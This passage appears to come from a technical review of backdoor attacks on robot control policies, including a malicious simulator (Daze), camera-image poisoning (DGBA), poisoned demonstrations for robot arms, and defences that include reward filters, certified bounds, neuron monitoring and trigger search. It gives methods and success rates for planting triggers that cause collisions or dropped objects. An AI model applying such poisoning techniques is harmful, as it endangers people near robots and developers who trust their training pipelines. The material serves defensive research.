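Johansson, in lecture notes for a control course at KTH, describes a saturated system as operating in open loop. Feedback works because a larger error produces a stronger correction, but once a command reaches its limit, a larger error can't strengthen it. Stein (2003) states that no controller with limited commands can stabilise an unstable system from every starting state, and that limits on how fast a command can change have the same effect as limits on its size.

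Stein's main example is the X-29, an experimental aircraft so unstable at some speeds that a small deviation would double in about 0.12 seconds without active control. In a simulation, the aircraft responded normally to small pilot commands, but with slightly larger ones the control surfaces reached their maximum rate of movement and the aircraft diverged. He also cites the 1989 crash of a Saab Gripen prototype, which press reports at the time blamed on control software that became unstable when the control surfaces reached their rate limits. Neither case involved an attacker, and the electronics apparently worked as designed in both.

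A machine that is stable on its own recovers when the power is cut, because its error shrinks without any command, for example by 10% a step. But a bad controller can still keep the motor at its limit. With $x' = 0.9x + u$ and $K=0.3$, the controller pushes in the wrong direction and the error grows. Once the command reaches its limit of 1, the error keeps rising towards 10 and settles there, with the motor at full force for as long as the controller runs.

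With $K=-2.1$, the controller pushes in the right direction but much too hard, and overshoots by more each time until the motor saturates. The error then alternates between about 0.53 and −0.53, and at 50 hertz the controller commands the motor to reverse at full force 50 times a second. A score based on position might barely reflect this, because the machine never moves far from where it should be.

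## Tests of poisoned controllers on physical robots

A backdoor learned in simulation can do physical harm only if it still works on a real robot. The robot's sensors have to detect the trigger despite noise, odd angles and poor light, and its motors have to turn the target action into roughly the movement the attacker wanted. Two studies from early 2026 tested this on wheeled robots trained by reinforcement learning. The attacker supplied the simulator in one study and altered the camera images used in training in the other.

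### A malicious simulator

In the Daze attack, by Rathbun and colleagues, the attacker works only through a published simulator, has no access to the users' rewards, and doesn't know what task the users will train for. The simulator has to make each change during training, before the outcome of the episode is known.

The method works because acting at random is a bad strategy in almost any task. Whenever the agent sees the trigger and doesn't take the target action, the simulator briefly randomises the agent's actions, so the agent learns to take the target action. The simulated physics and the rewards stay accurate throughout.

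Rathbun and colleagues proved that any optimal policy for a task altered in this way takes the target action whenever the trigger is present, and that it is also optimal for the original task when the trigger is absent. Both theorems assume that random actions are never part of an optimal policy.

The one-joint arm shows why the assumption matters. When the arm is low, a single random action reduces the agent's expected return from 9.76 to about 9.27, so the agent has a reason to avoid random actions. When the arm is level, it stays level whatever the agent does, so random actions don't reduce the expected return and the simulator can't use them to teach the agent anything. Rathbun and colleagues argue that the attack should still work in most tasks that break the assumption, provided the agent might later reach a state where random actions do harm. A walking robot would easily meet this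 condition because it can fall at almost any moment.

Like those for SleeperNets, the proofs cover only optimal policies, so the researchers also trained PPO agents on three standard MuJoCo tasks and on simulated versions of two robot tasks. They counted an attack as successful if every part of the command was within 0.2 of the target, on a scale from −1 to 1. The table gives averages over five training runs.

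| Simulated task | Attack success rate | Return without trigger, poisoned | Return, unpoisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 92.4% | 1,628 | 1,736 |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 2,322 | 2,085 |
| Reacher, a two-joint arm | 98.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Turtlebot2 crossing an intersection | 92.3% | 227 | 238 |
| Fetch robot carrying a ball | 93.2% | 393 | 441 |

Clean performance was about 5% lower at the intersection, 6% lower in Half-Cheetah and 11% lower in the Fetch task, where results varied a lot between runs. Clean performance did not fall in the other two tasks. The trigger appeared on 1% of training steps, and the simulator randomised the agent's actions on a further 0.2% to 2.3%.

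Versions of TrojDRL and SleeperNets did worse in most of these tasks, even though both could read and change the rewards. SleeperNets never exceeded 7.5% in the MuJoCo tasks. It reached 99.8% at the intersection, but the average return without the trigger fell to 159, a drop that a developer would probably notice. Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt both attacks to continuous commands themselves, so these results are weak evidence that reward poisoning is inherently worse.

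The MuJoCo attacks were also tested under favourable conditions, because the trigger was an artificial marker added to the policy's inputs that no real sensor would produce. Success rates depended heavily on how the researchers tuned the attack, ranging from 25% to 98% in Hopper.

### A collision and a dropped ball

Rathbun and colleagues then ran the poisoned policies on real robots with depth cameras. In the first task, a Turtlebot2 had to wait for a second robot to clear an intersection before crossing it. It did this safely without the trigger, but drove into the other robot when the trigger was in view. In one video, it had begun to stop but drove on when the trigger came into view.

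The reward function gave the Turtlebot2 200 points for reaching its goal and subtracted 100 for a collision. This reward was sensible, and nobody had tampered with it. The target action, driving straight ahead at full speed, is a reasonable way to cross an empty intersection and did harm only because the other robot was in the way.

In the second task, a Fetch robot had to balance a ball on a plate while it drove to a table 3 metres away. Without the trigger, it moved slowly and delivered the ball. With the trigger, it turned sharply left, hit a nearby wall and dropped the ball.

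The published evidence for these tests consists of videos, plus velocity records from two runs per task, one with the trigger and one without. In the triggered run, the Turtlebot2 accelerated forward and almost never turned. The Fetch robot accelerated forward in both runs. With the trigger, it almost always turned left, while in the clean run it used a range of turning speeds to keep the ball balanced.

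These records are good evidence that the backdoor can transfer to hardware, but they don't include a success rate. The 92.3% and 93.2% in the table come from simulation, and the rates on the real robots could be much lower. The researchers also made the real rooms closely resemble the simulated ones, with almost the same dimensions and flat walls to hide the background. They report that the real depth images were noisier than the simulated ones, but this made little difference to the policy. A cluttered warehouse would be a harder test for both the attack and the robot's ordinary task.

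### When the attacker controls only the camera

*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* reports success rates from a physical robot. Its attack, DGBA, targets a TurtleBot3 Burger that has to reach a goal indoors without hitting fixed obstacles. The robot's policy combines a camera image with 36 distance readings from a laser range sensor. Only the camera can detect the trigger.

The researchers trained each policy in simulation and then tested it on the real robot. For the poisoned policies, they added triggers to 5% of the training steps. The attacker wanted the robot to turn left, turn right, drive straight on or stop when the trigger appeared. The researchers compared DGBA with three earlier attacks, including BadRL, which concentrates its changes on the most influential training steps. They also repeated the tests with TRPO, an older algorithm related to PPO.

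| Attack | PPO: attack success | PPO: reached goal without trigger | TRPO: attack success | TRPO: reached goal without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.1% | – | 93.4% |
| SleeperNets | 21.3% | 88.7% | 11.9% | 87.9% |
| TrojDRL | 34.5% | 85.6% | 43.9% | 82.5% |
| BadRL | 57.0% | 87.3% | 46.5% | 88.2% |
| DGBA | 83.5% | 89.1% | 76.3% | 90.7% |

SleeperNets had succeeded 100% of the time on a simulated wheeled robot by altering its lidar readings. On the TurtleBot3, it succeeded only about a fifth of the time against controllers trained with PPO, and less often against those trained with TRPO.

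The paper's explanation is that a sensor outside the attacker's control makes the trigger less consistent. The policy computes its command from both inputs together:

$$a = \pi(x, s)$$

where $x$ is the camera image and $s$ the set of laser readings. The trigger changes $x$ in much the same way each time, but $s$ depends on where the robot happens to be. A policy that learned to turn right on seeing the trigger in open space may not do so beside a wall, because the rest of its input is different.

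The laser readings can also counteract the trigger. Suppose, as a simplification, that the trigger shifts the steering command 1.0 to the right, while a nearby wall on the right shifts it 1.4 to the left. The robot will then steer left, away from the wall, and the attack will fail where it would have caused a collision.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't separate it from other possible causes. When the researchers removed the part of DGBA meant to cope with changing sensor readings, attack success fell from 83.5% to 43.4%. But it also fell to 56.7% when they removed the part that prepares the attack for changes in lighting and viewpoint, which has nothing to do with the laser sensor. They did not test a robot that had only a camera, so some of the earlier attacks' poor results may reflect the difference between simulated and real images. DGBA still succeeded in most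 trials, so a second sensor is not much of a defence by itself.

Poisoning more of the data brought diminishing returns. Raising the share of training steps with triggers from 5% to 15% increased attack success from 83.5% to 89.4%, but the robot then reached its goal in only 81.6% of trials without the trigger. A client who knew that an unpoisoned policy should succeed in about 91% of those trials would have some reason to be suspicious.

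The attack also seems to need more access than the paper's threat model describes. Under that model, the attacker can only add triggers to a small share of the training data. In the experiments, however, the attacker uses the learner's estimates to choose which steps to alter, then trains the policy directly towards the target commands on those steps. Someone who only supplied images could do neither, unlike a contractor who ran the training.

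### Comparing the two studies

The Daze attacker needs less access than the DGBA attacker, but there is less physical evidence for the attack. DGBA has success rates measured on hardware, but its attacker must be involved in the training itself. Neither study shows that someone who only published a simulator could reliably control a real robot.

The DGBA figures are also uncertain because the paper reports percentages without the number of trials. With 50 triggered trials, the margin of error on 83.5% would be about ten percentage points, and with 200 it would be about five. The gap between DGBA and the earlier attacks is probably too large to be chance unless there were very few trials, but the 2-point difference in clean performance could easily be chance.

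In the DGBA tests, an attack succeeded if the robot carried out the target behaviour, so a success was not necessarily a collision either. One of the four target behaviours was to stop, which might be a serious problem on a road or a production line, but not in an empty room.

Both studies used wheeled robots in prepared indoor spaces, and the researchers put the trigger where the robot would see it when the target action mattered. The TurtleBot3's top speed was about a sixth of normal walking pace, and it was programmed to stop after a collision. The same kind of mistake could do far more damage in a heavier or faster machine, though such a machine would usually have more safeguards.

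The policies in both studies chose wheel speeds or driving speeds, and the robots' own controllers converted these into motor commands. So neither study tests what a poisoned policy could do to a joint whose target angle it sets directly, as on a legged robot. The reported harms are a collision, a crash into a wall and a dropped ball. Neither study reports a broken motor or gearbox, or any measurements of motor current or temperature.

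### Later tests on robot arms

Most of the physical tests later in 2026 used robot arms trained by imitation learning, in which the robot learns to copy recorded demonstrations. This method has no reward to poison, so these tests provide little evidence about the reward and simulator attacks described earlier. They do add evidence on whether a backdoor survives on real hardware.

In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) attacked a low-cost SO-101 arm that picks up a toy brick. The arm ran a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The trigger was a word in the instruction. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested two commercial arms, a FANUC and an xArm 6, on sorting and packing. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried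 a harder attack, in which the trigger made an AgileX PiPER arm pick up a different object from the one in its instructions and place it somewhere else.

| Study | Altered demonstrations | Result with trigger | Success without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bühler and Schutera | 3, added to 320 clean ones | Failed the task in all 90 trials | About 50% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 5, or 10% of the data | Attacker's outcome in 36 of 40 trials | 37 of 40 trials |
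| Huang and colleagues | 2 per task, added to 200 clean ones | Attacker's outcome in 46 of 80 trials | 48 of 80 trials |

A few bad demonstrations were enough in each case, though all three datasets were small. Bühler and Schutera note that nobody knows whether three bad demonstrations would still be enough in a much larger collection. If the attacker instead had to alter the same share of episodes, about 1%, they would need to alter roughly 230 in a shared collection of 22,900.

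The PiPER arm failed its instructed task in 72 of 80 triggered trials, but this figure exaggerates the effect of the backdoor because the arm also failed 30 of 80 trials with an unpoisoned model. The 46 triggered trials (57.5%) in which it completed the attacker's task are more informative, because an arm is unlikely to do that by accident. Huang and colleagues say this result shows that the attack is feasible, not that it is uniformly reliable. The success rate is also well below the 80.3% that their attack averaged on the same type of model in simulation.

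The SO-101 arm's results had a similar complication, because adding the unfamiliar trigger word to the instruction reduced even the unpoisoned model's success rate from about 50% to 27.8%. After training with one altered demonstration, the success rate with the trigger was 6.7%, though the arm still made plausible movements towards the brick. With three altered demonstrations, the trigger made the arm lock into a single pose chosen by the attacker. This is clearer evidence of a backdoor than the drop in success rate, since a model disrupted only by an unfamiliar word would be unlikely to produce that pose.

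The harm was again modest. The industrial arms dropped a screw or a piece of wire while lifting it. But Zhang and colleagues point out that industrial controllers clip or stop movements that exceed their limits on speed, torque or force, so an attacker has good reason to choose a wrong action that stays within those limits, such as dropping a part at the wrong moment.

There is even less physical evidence for legged robots. *StepTrigger* (2026) planted a backdoor in the high-level planner of a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, triggered by foot contact with a certain kind of ground. The planner chose the attacker's target for 76.25% of the samples with the real trigger, and the correct target for 92.5% of those with similar but harmless contact. These figures come from an offline evaluation, not from trials of the attack on a walking robot. They suggest that a robot might be vulnerable to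 triggers that no camera could see, which earlier attacks on edited images did not test.

Researchers have also extended the malicious-simulator idea to learned world models, which some developers now use in place of a conventional simulator. In *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines*, Rathbun, Agha and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in PPO agents trained inside a world model by altering video frames that the model took as its starting point. The attacker needed full knowledge of the world model but no access to the training process. The agents performed a simple simulated navigation task, and the researchers say the attack remains unverified in realistic training pipelines.

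### Incidents outside the laboratory

No real-world accident caused by a poisoned robot policy appears to be publicly documented. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a crash caused by a backdoor would look much like one caused by an ordinary software fault, and an investigator would need the trigger or the training records to tell them apart. Still, few deployed machines run policies trained end to end with reinforcement learning, and an attacker who wants to cause damage often has easier options.

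In a case from May 2026, the security researcher Andreas Makris took control of robot lawnmowers over the internet, according to *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents. As a demonstration, he steered a mower in the United States from Germany and nearly ran over an editor from the technology site The Verge. Poor security let him send commands to the mowers directly, so he did not need to tamper with their training.

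## Detecting and limiting poisoned training signals

Developers can look for poisoning before, during or after training. Most defences compare suspect data or behaviour with a trusted reference, such as clean rewards, recordings or test runs. A developer who trained in an untrusted simulator may have none of these.

### Checking sources before training

The easiest precaution is to establish provenance: who wrote the simulator, who collected the data, who trained any downloaded policy, and whether anyone has changed the files since. A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, reveals later changes but doesn't protect against a publisher who is the attacker. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who corrupt whole recordings during collection from attackers who edit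 single steps afterwards. A checksum made at the end of collection would expose the later edits but not the corrupted recordings.

For simulators, Rathbun and colleagues recommend open-source or in-house software, because the developer can search the code for malicious behaviour. They add that code analysis can fail. One difficulty is that ordinary domain randomisation also disturbs what the agent sees and does, so a reviewer cannot treat every odd disturbance as tampering. The simulator's output is harder to search than its code because there is far more of it. Developers often run thousands of copies of a task at once, and at one sample per second, a person would need about 62 years to look through the legged robot's 1.966 billion training samples.

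A downloaded policy has no source code to search. Its user can test the policy as it is or train a new one from trusted components, which removes the benefit of downloading a policy.

### Checking rewards during training

Rathbun and colleagues consider altered rewards much easier to detect than an altered simulator, because a reward is a single number and usually follows from a fixed rule. A developer with a trusted copy of the reward code can recompute each reward from the recorded states and compare it with the recorded reward, which would expose even tiny edits. This check cannot detect attacks that leave the rewards unchanged, such as Daze, because the recomputed rewards will match the recorded ones.

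A developer can also clip every reward to the task's natural range:

$$\hat r = \max(r_{\min},\ \min(r_{\max},\ r))$$

This limits the effect of oversized rewards, such as those in the unrestricted SleeperNets attack, but has no effect on attacks whose rewards stay within the range, such as the reward swap in the two-state example or the inception attack.

Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026), in *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS*, added a filter for unusual rewards. After clipping a reward, their program keeps it only if

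$$|\hat r - m| \le \chi\, v$$

where $m$ and $v$ are the mean and standard deviation of recently accepted rewards, and $\chi$ sets how strict the filter is. The agent learns nothing from a step whose reward fails the test. With a mean of 1, a standard deviation of 0.2 and $\chi$ of 2, the filter accepts rewards from 0.6 to 1.4. It would reject a reward that an attacker had flipped from 1 to −1, but accept one that the attacker had reduced from 1 to 0.7.

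The filter needs a few clean rewards to start with, and Tashman and Cherkaoui used ten. They tested it in a simulated wireless network, where the attacker reversed the sign of the reward whenever the agent was doing well. The agent performed better and more steadily with the filter than without it. The published test covers only reversed rewards, though in one setting shrinking the rewards had done more harm than reversing them.

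Robot tasks often depend on rare, extreme rewards, which a filter like this might discard. The Turtlebot2 in the Daze experiments, for example, received small rewards on most steps and a much larger reward or penalty when it reached its goal or collided. A strict filter could discard the goal reward and collision penalty, leaving the robot to train only on the small rewards.

### Learning from rewards that may be false

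Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues showed that the structure of some tasks makes them resistant to reward poisoning, but developers can rarely choose a task for that reason. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) instead changes the learner so that it treats its rewards as possibly poisoned and estimates what the true ones might have been.

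This is possible because they assume an economical attacker, who makes the smallest change, measured by its Euclidean norm, that puts the target policy ahead of every other policy by a margin $\varepsilon$. Many different true rewards could have led to the rewards that the learner sees. The learner chooses the policy that does best in the worst of these cases:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_R\ \rho^\pi(R) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat R = \mathcal{A}(R,\pi^\dagger,\varepsilon)$$

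Here $\hat R$ is the list of poisoned rewards, and $\mathcal{A}(R,\pi^\dagger,\varepsilon)$ is what the attacker would produce from true rewards $R$. The score $\rho$ is a policy's expected return multiplied by $1-\gamma$, which puts it on the same scale as a single reward. The learner does not start out knowing the target policy $\pi^\dagger$ but can compute it, because $\pi^\dagger$ is the best policy under the poisoned rewards.

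Suppose a gripper repeatedly chooses between a firm grip, whose true reward is 1, and a loose grip, whose true reward is 0. An attacker wants the loose grip to appear better by 0.2. The smallest change to the rewards that achieves this gives the loose grip 0.6 and the firm grip 0.4. An ordinary learner would then always choose the loose grip and earn a true reward of 0.

The defended learner sees a reward exactly 0.2 higher for the loose grip than for the firm one. An attacker who changes rewards as little as possible gives the target only the lead it needs, so a lead of exactly that size suggests possible tampering. The true rewards could be $0.6-x$ for the loose grip and $0.4+x$ for the firm one, for any $x \ge 0$. If the learner picked the loose grip more than half the time, a large $x$ could make its true score arbitrarily low. Choosing each grip half the time has the best worst case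 of any policy, because it earns 0.5 whatever $x$ is, and it recovers half of the reward the learner lost to the attack.

Banihashem and colleagues proved that the defence policy's score under the true rewards is never lower than its score under the poisoned ones. The developer can calculate the poisoned score, and so knows the least that the policy will truly earn. They also limited how far the defence policy can fall short of the best policy. When actions have no effect on which states come next, as with the gripper, this shortfall is at most

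$$\max\left\{\hat\Delta,\ \tfrac12\left(\Delta^\dagger+\varepsilon\right)+\hat\Delta-\varepsilon\right\}$$

where $\Delta^\dagger$ is the target policy's shortfall under the true rewards, and $\hat\Delta$ is how far the defence policy trails the target policy under the poisoned ones. For the gripper, $\Delta^\dagger$ is 1 and $\hat\Delta$ is 0.1, so the limit is 0.5, exactly the shortfall that occurs. The limit becomes weaker as actions have more effect on later states. In some tasks it does not hold at all, and the defence policy can do worse than the attacker's. This is a serious restriction for robots, whose actions nearly always affect what happens next.

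In a chain of four states, the target policy scored −0.42 under the true rewards, the defence policy 0.03 and the best policy 0.34. The other tests used tasks with 9 and 18 states. Adding random noise to the rewards after the attack made the defence less effective, because the leads no longer matched the margin exactly.

The method does not need clean rewards, but it requires correct transition probabilities, a finite list of states and actions, and that every policy visit every state. The developer must also set an upper limit for the attacker's margin. If the limit is too low, the learner adopts the target policy. If it is too high, the learner may treat unaltered rewards as poisoned. For example, if 0.6 and 0.4 had been the gripper's true rewards, the defence would have reduced its score from 0.6 to 0.5. The learner cannot tell from the rewards alone whether they have been altered.

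### Certified limits on the damage

A certified defence comes with a proof that a given amount of poisoning can do only so much harm. Liu and colleagues built one for recorded data with differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise during training so that no single record has much influence. They trained 50 policies in this way for each task. If an attacker changes up to a set number of records, the expected return still satisfies

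$$J(\text{poisoned}) \ \ge\ e^{-\eta}\left(J(\text{clean}) - b\,\delta\right)$$

where $b$ is the highest possible return and $\delta$ is a small allowance for error. The number $\eta$ measures how much the altered records can shift the outcome of training, and it grows with the number of records. If $\delta$ is close to zero and $\eta$ is 0.69, the poisoned policy keeps at least half of the clean return. Liu and colleagues also derived a tighter version of this bound, which gave better guarantees in all their tests.

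In the Atari game Freeway, one method could guarantee that the return would fall by no more than half with 7.17% of the recorded runs poisoned. An earlier method, COPA, could guarantee this with only 0.008% poisoned. This comparison probably exaggerates the improvement. The Freeway dataset contained 976 runs, and 0.008% of that is less than a tenth of one run, so COPA's figure presumably comes from a larger dataset.

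A direct comparison of the new method with COPA measured how many runs an attacker could alter without changing an individual action that the policies choose. The two methods scored similarly on clean data, but in Freeway the new method tolerated an average of 59 altered runs, compared with 10 for COPA. In Breakout, the averages were about 8 and 7.

The noise also makes the policies worse at their tasks. The table shows average scores on clean data. HalfCheetah is the only simulated robot of the three.

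| Task | No noise | Least noise | Most noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 20.1 | 16.9 | 16.0 |
| Breakout | 385.4 | 366.6 | 268.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 96.5 | 90.5 | 83.4 |

More noise gives a stronger guarantee, so the developer has to decide how much performance to give up. Performance fell by between 5% and 16% with the least noise and between 14% and 30% with the most.

A guarantee about average return offers little protection against backdoors, because a backdoored policy earns its normal return until the trigger appears. The guarantee for single actions is more useful, since it can apply to any input, but Liu and colleagues tested it only in the two games. They define both guarantees relative to a clean dataset. Developers can train the policy without knowing which records are bad, but they need a trustworthy version of the task to measure returns in. Liu and colleagues used 500 test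 runs for each.

### Monitoring a finished policy

After training, the developer can check the policy itself for signs of a backdoor. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) compares eight earlier defences of this kind, some designed for image classifiers. Five need clean data and six need access to the network's weights.

Some methods clean the policy's inputs by removing patterns that do not appear in clean recordings. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, one of these methods used 12,000 clean steps to raise a backdoored Pong agent's score with the trigger present from 0.03 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024), the same method took several days on Breakout, longer than it took to train the agent. Researchers have since defeated some published defences, including methods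 that clean inputs.

Vyas and colleagues instead monitored the neurons in the agent's network. Their agent had to cross a small grid without stepping in lava, and its backdoor made it walk into the lava when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, it succeeded in about 95% of episodes, as did an agent with no backdoor. The researchers recorded how strongly 64 of the network's neurons responded during 10,000 episodes without the trigger. They then flagged any new episode in which too many of these neurons responded unusually strongly or weakly.

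The best detector caught 92% of the episodes with a trigger, wrongly flagged 3% of those without one, and needed very little computation. But the researchers chose it from 720 combinations of settings by testing them against a known trigger. A user who did not know the trigger could still adjust the rate of false alarms on clean episodes, but could not measure how many triggers the detector missed.

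Even a 3% false alarm rate is high if triggers are rare. If one episode in 10,000 contained a trigger, there would be about 300 false alarms for each real trigger. Vyas and colleagues suggest handing control to a person after an alarm, which would be impractical with so many false alarms. They also classified whole episodes, so their results do not show whether an alarm would come before the agent reached the lava.

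The method needs the network's weights and the original, untampered environment. A developer who distrusts the simulator could record clean episodes on the physical robot, but 10,000 episodes of 30 seconds each would take 83 hours of continuous operation.

### Searching for the trigger

Plan2Cleanse needs neither clean data nor the policy's weights. Chen and colleagues treat the search for a trigger as a planning problem. In their main tests, the trigger is a sequence of moves by an opponent, as in BACKDOORL. The program tries sequences in a simulator and scores each one by the policy's return with its sign reversed:

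$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,t-1}(-r_t)\right]$$

A high score means the sequence made the policy perform badly. The program uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible sequences and concentrates on the branches that have done the most harm so far.

The researchers tested the search method on two simulated running contests, one between four-legged bodies (Ant) and one between human-shaped bodies (Humanoid), and on a controller for a simulated mobile-phone network. They ran each search 500 times, with up to 1,000 episodes per search. The table shows how often each method found a working trigger. PolicyCleanse, an earlier method, trains a separate agent to look for triggers.

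| Task | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Humanoid | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Phone network, backdoor easy to activate | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Phone network, moderate | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Phone network, hard to activate | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

The search found no triggers in clean policies. In Humanoid, it needed an average of 46 simulated steps per trigger, compared with 765 for PolicyCleanse.

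After finding a trigger, Plan2Cleanse checks for similar moves while the policy is in use. When it detects one, it plans a few steps ahead and replaces the policy's action if another looks better. In Humanoid, the backdoored policy won 34.7% of contests against an opponent that used the trigger. With the defence, it won 53.3%, more than the 47.0% of a clean policy. Planning must therefore have improved the policy's play as well as countering the backdoor, so the gain overstates how well the defence removes backdoors. In Ant, the defended policy won only 31.3%, compared with 40.3% after treatment with PolicyCleanse. In Pong, Plan2Cleanse raised the score with the trigger present from 0.03 to 0.95.

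Replanning may be too slow for a robot. A policy that runs at 50 hertz has 0.02 seconds for each action. Each correction in the phone network took 0.026 seconds on a desktop computer with only 50 simulated steps, and each correction in Humanoid took about 2,000 steps. Running many simulations in parallel would help. A developer could also use replanning only before release, when speed matters less.

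The search can miss rare triggers and offers no guarantee. Because it looks for low returns, it would also miss a backdoor that strained a motor without affecting the score. Chen and colleagues let the developer add other signs of harm to the score, but the simulator would have to model them. A simulator supplied by the attacker is also a problem, because the search can find only what happens in it.

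### Defences on physical robots

Researchers tested the reward, certification, activation and planning methods above only in simulation. In two 2026 studies, researchers tried input cleaning on real robots, but those robots had learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning.

Zhang and colleagues defended a backdoored industrial arm that sorts objects. Their program uses clean demonstrations to learn which parts of the camera image matter for the task. It then searches the rest of the image for anything that draws unusual attention from the policy, and removes it before the policy chooses an action. With the trigger present, the arm completed its task in all five trials, but the attack also worked in one of them, and the paper does not explain how one trial could count as both.

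They also tried fine-tuning, which means training the policy further on clean data. The attack still worked in three or four of five trials, depending on the amount of fine-tuning, and the arm never completed its task. Five trials are too few to measure either method's reliability. A defence that worked only 55% of the time would still succeed in all five trials about 5% of the time.

Input cleaning hardly slowed the robot arm. With the software running on a powerful graphics card, the arm completed 32 cycles in ten minutes with the defence and 31 without it. On a small computer of the kind that robots carry, it completed 29 with the defence and 32 without it. The method defends only against visual triggers in the background of the image.

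Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Betrays*, tested a similar defence, Bera, on a desktop robot with two arms and on two humanoids. It measures how far the network's internal description $z$ of each patch of the image lies from those in clean episodes:

$$(z-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the clean average and $\Sigma$ describes the normal variation around it. If a patch lies too far from the average and also attracts unusual attention, Bera hides it and uses another network to fill in the gap from the rest of the image. Li and colleagues report that this made attacks much less successful and preserved normal performance. Bera needs access to the network's internal values, but it does not need the original training data. Its clean examples come from about a fifth of the episodes in which the robot completed its new task, so a developer could collect them without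 relying on whoever supplied the model.

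## How simulators represent the limits of real motors and joints

The defences described so far are meant to detect poisoned data or policies. Engineers also build the limits of the hardware into the simulator so that policies work on real robots. This isn't meant to stop attackers, but it affects how much harm a policy can learn to do. A policy may learn movements that the robot can't perform if the simulated motor can push twice as hard as the real one. Training also gives the policy no incentive to land gently if the simulated gears never break.

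### How excessive commands damage a robot

Overheating is the slowest kind of damage. A motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current, and the current heats the windings:

$$\tau = K i, \qquad P = i^2 R$$

where $i$ is the current, $K$ a constant of the motor, $R$ the electrical resistance and $P$ the heating power. Doubling the torque therefore quadruples the heat. Google DeepMind's *MuJoCo DC Motor Model* gives an equation for the winding temperature $T$:

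$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{1}{C}\left(P - \frac{T-T_a}{R_T}\right)$$

$T_a$ is the temperature of the surroundings, $C$ the heat needed to warm the motor by one degree, and $R_T$ its resistance to losing heat. Under a constant load, the motor's temperature levels off at $T_a + R_T P$. Manufacturers usually give one current limit for continuous use and another, typically 5 to 10 times higher, for short bursts.

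Most robot motors drive their joints through gears. When a foot hits the ground, the force travels back up the leg into those gears and can break one within a few hundredths of a second. This can happen even when the motor isn't pushing hard, so a limit on commanded torque doesn't prevent it.

Driving a joint into its mechanical stop also loads the gears. When the limb halts, the motor's rotor is still spinning, and the gear teeth have to absorb its energy. Gearing makes this worse, because a rotor behind a gear ratio of $N$ acts at the joint as if its inertia were $N^2$ times larger. For example, a rotor with an inertia of 0.0001 kg m² behind a 10:1 gear has an effective inertia of 0.01 kg m² at the joint. At a joint speed of 20 radians per second, it has 2 joules of kinetic energy, about as much as a 200-gram weight gains when dropped from one metre.

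In a self-collision, two parts of the robot hit each other. This can happen even when every joint is within its permitted range, because self-collision depends on the combination of joint angles.

Commands can also trip the robot's protective electronics. A motor that brakes hard acts as a generator and sends current back towards the battery, which can make the electronics cut the power. This protects the motor, but a robot that loses power in the middle of a jump will fall.

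### Torque that falls with speed

The simplest simulated limits are a fixed maximum torque, which the simulator applies by clipping, and a fixed maximum speed. On a graph of torque against speed, they form a rectangle. Real motors have differently shaped limits, because a turning motor generates a voltage that opposes its supply. If $V$ is the supply voltage and $\omega$ the speed, then

$$V = iR + K\omega, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \tau = \frac{K}{R}\,(V - K\omega)$$

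At standstill, the whole supply voltage drives current through the windings, and the motor produces its largest torque, $\tau_0 = KV/R$. At the speed $\omega_0 = V/K$, the two voltages cancel and no torque is left. Between these points the available torque falls in a straight line:

$$\tau_{\text{available}} = \tau_0\left(1 - \frac{\omega}{\omega_0}\right)$$

If a motor produces 30 newton-metres at standstill and has a top speed of 20 radians per second, it has 30 × (1 − 10/20) = 15 newton-metres available at 10 radians per second.

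| Speed (rad/s) | Real torque available (N m) | Torque under a fixed limit (N m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 5 | 22.5 | 30 |
| 10 | 15 | 30 |
| 15 | 7.5 | 30 |
| 20 | 0 | 30 |

With a fixed limit of 30 newton-metres, the simulated robot can apply twice as much torque as the real motor at 10 radians per second and four times as much at 15. Because power is torque times speed, the fixed limit also allows up to 600 watts, while the real motor never delivers more than 150.

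Engineers call the combinations of torque and speed that a motor can produce its motor operating region. Most motors also have a current limit, which caps the torque at low speeds. If the example motor had a cap of 20 newton-metres, it could deliver all 20 up to about 6.7 radians per second, and the sloping line would take over from there. The physics simulator Newton combines the two limits like this:

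$$\tau_{\max} = \min\left(\tau_0\left(1-\tfrac{\omega}{\omega_0}\right),\ \tau_{\text{cap}}\right), \qquad \tau_{\min} = \max\left(-\tau_0\left(1+\tfrac{\omega}{\omega_0}\right),\ -\tau_{\text{cap}}\right)$$

The second formula covers torque in the other direction, which brakes a joint that is moving forwards. Without the cap, it would allow the example motor 45 newton-metres of braking torque at 10 radians per second. During braking, the voltage the motor generates adds to the supply voltage, so a motor can often brake harder than it can drive.

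*OmniXtreme* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats braking differently. It sets separate torque limits for driving and braking a humanoid's joints, but reduces both to zero at high speed. It also subtracts friction from the clipped torque.

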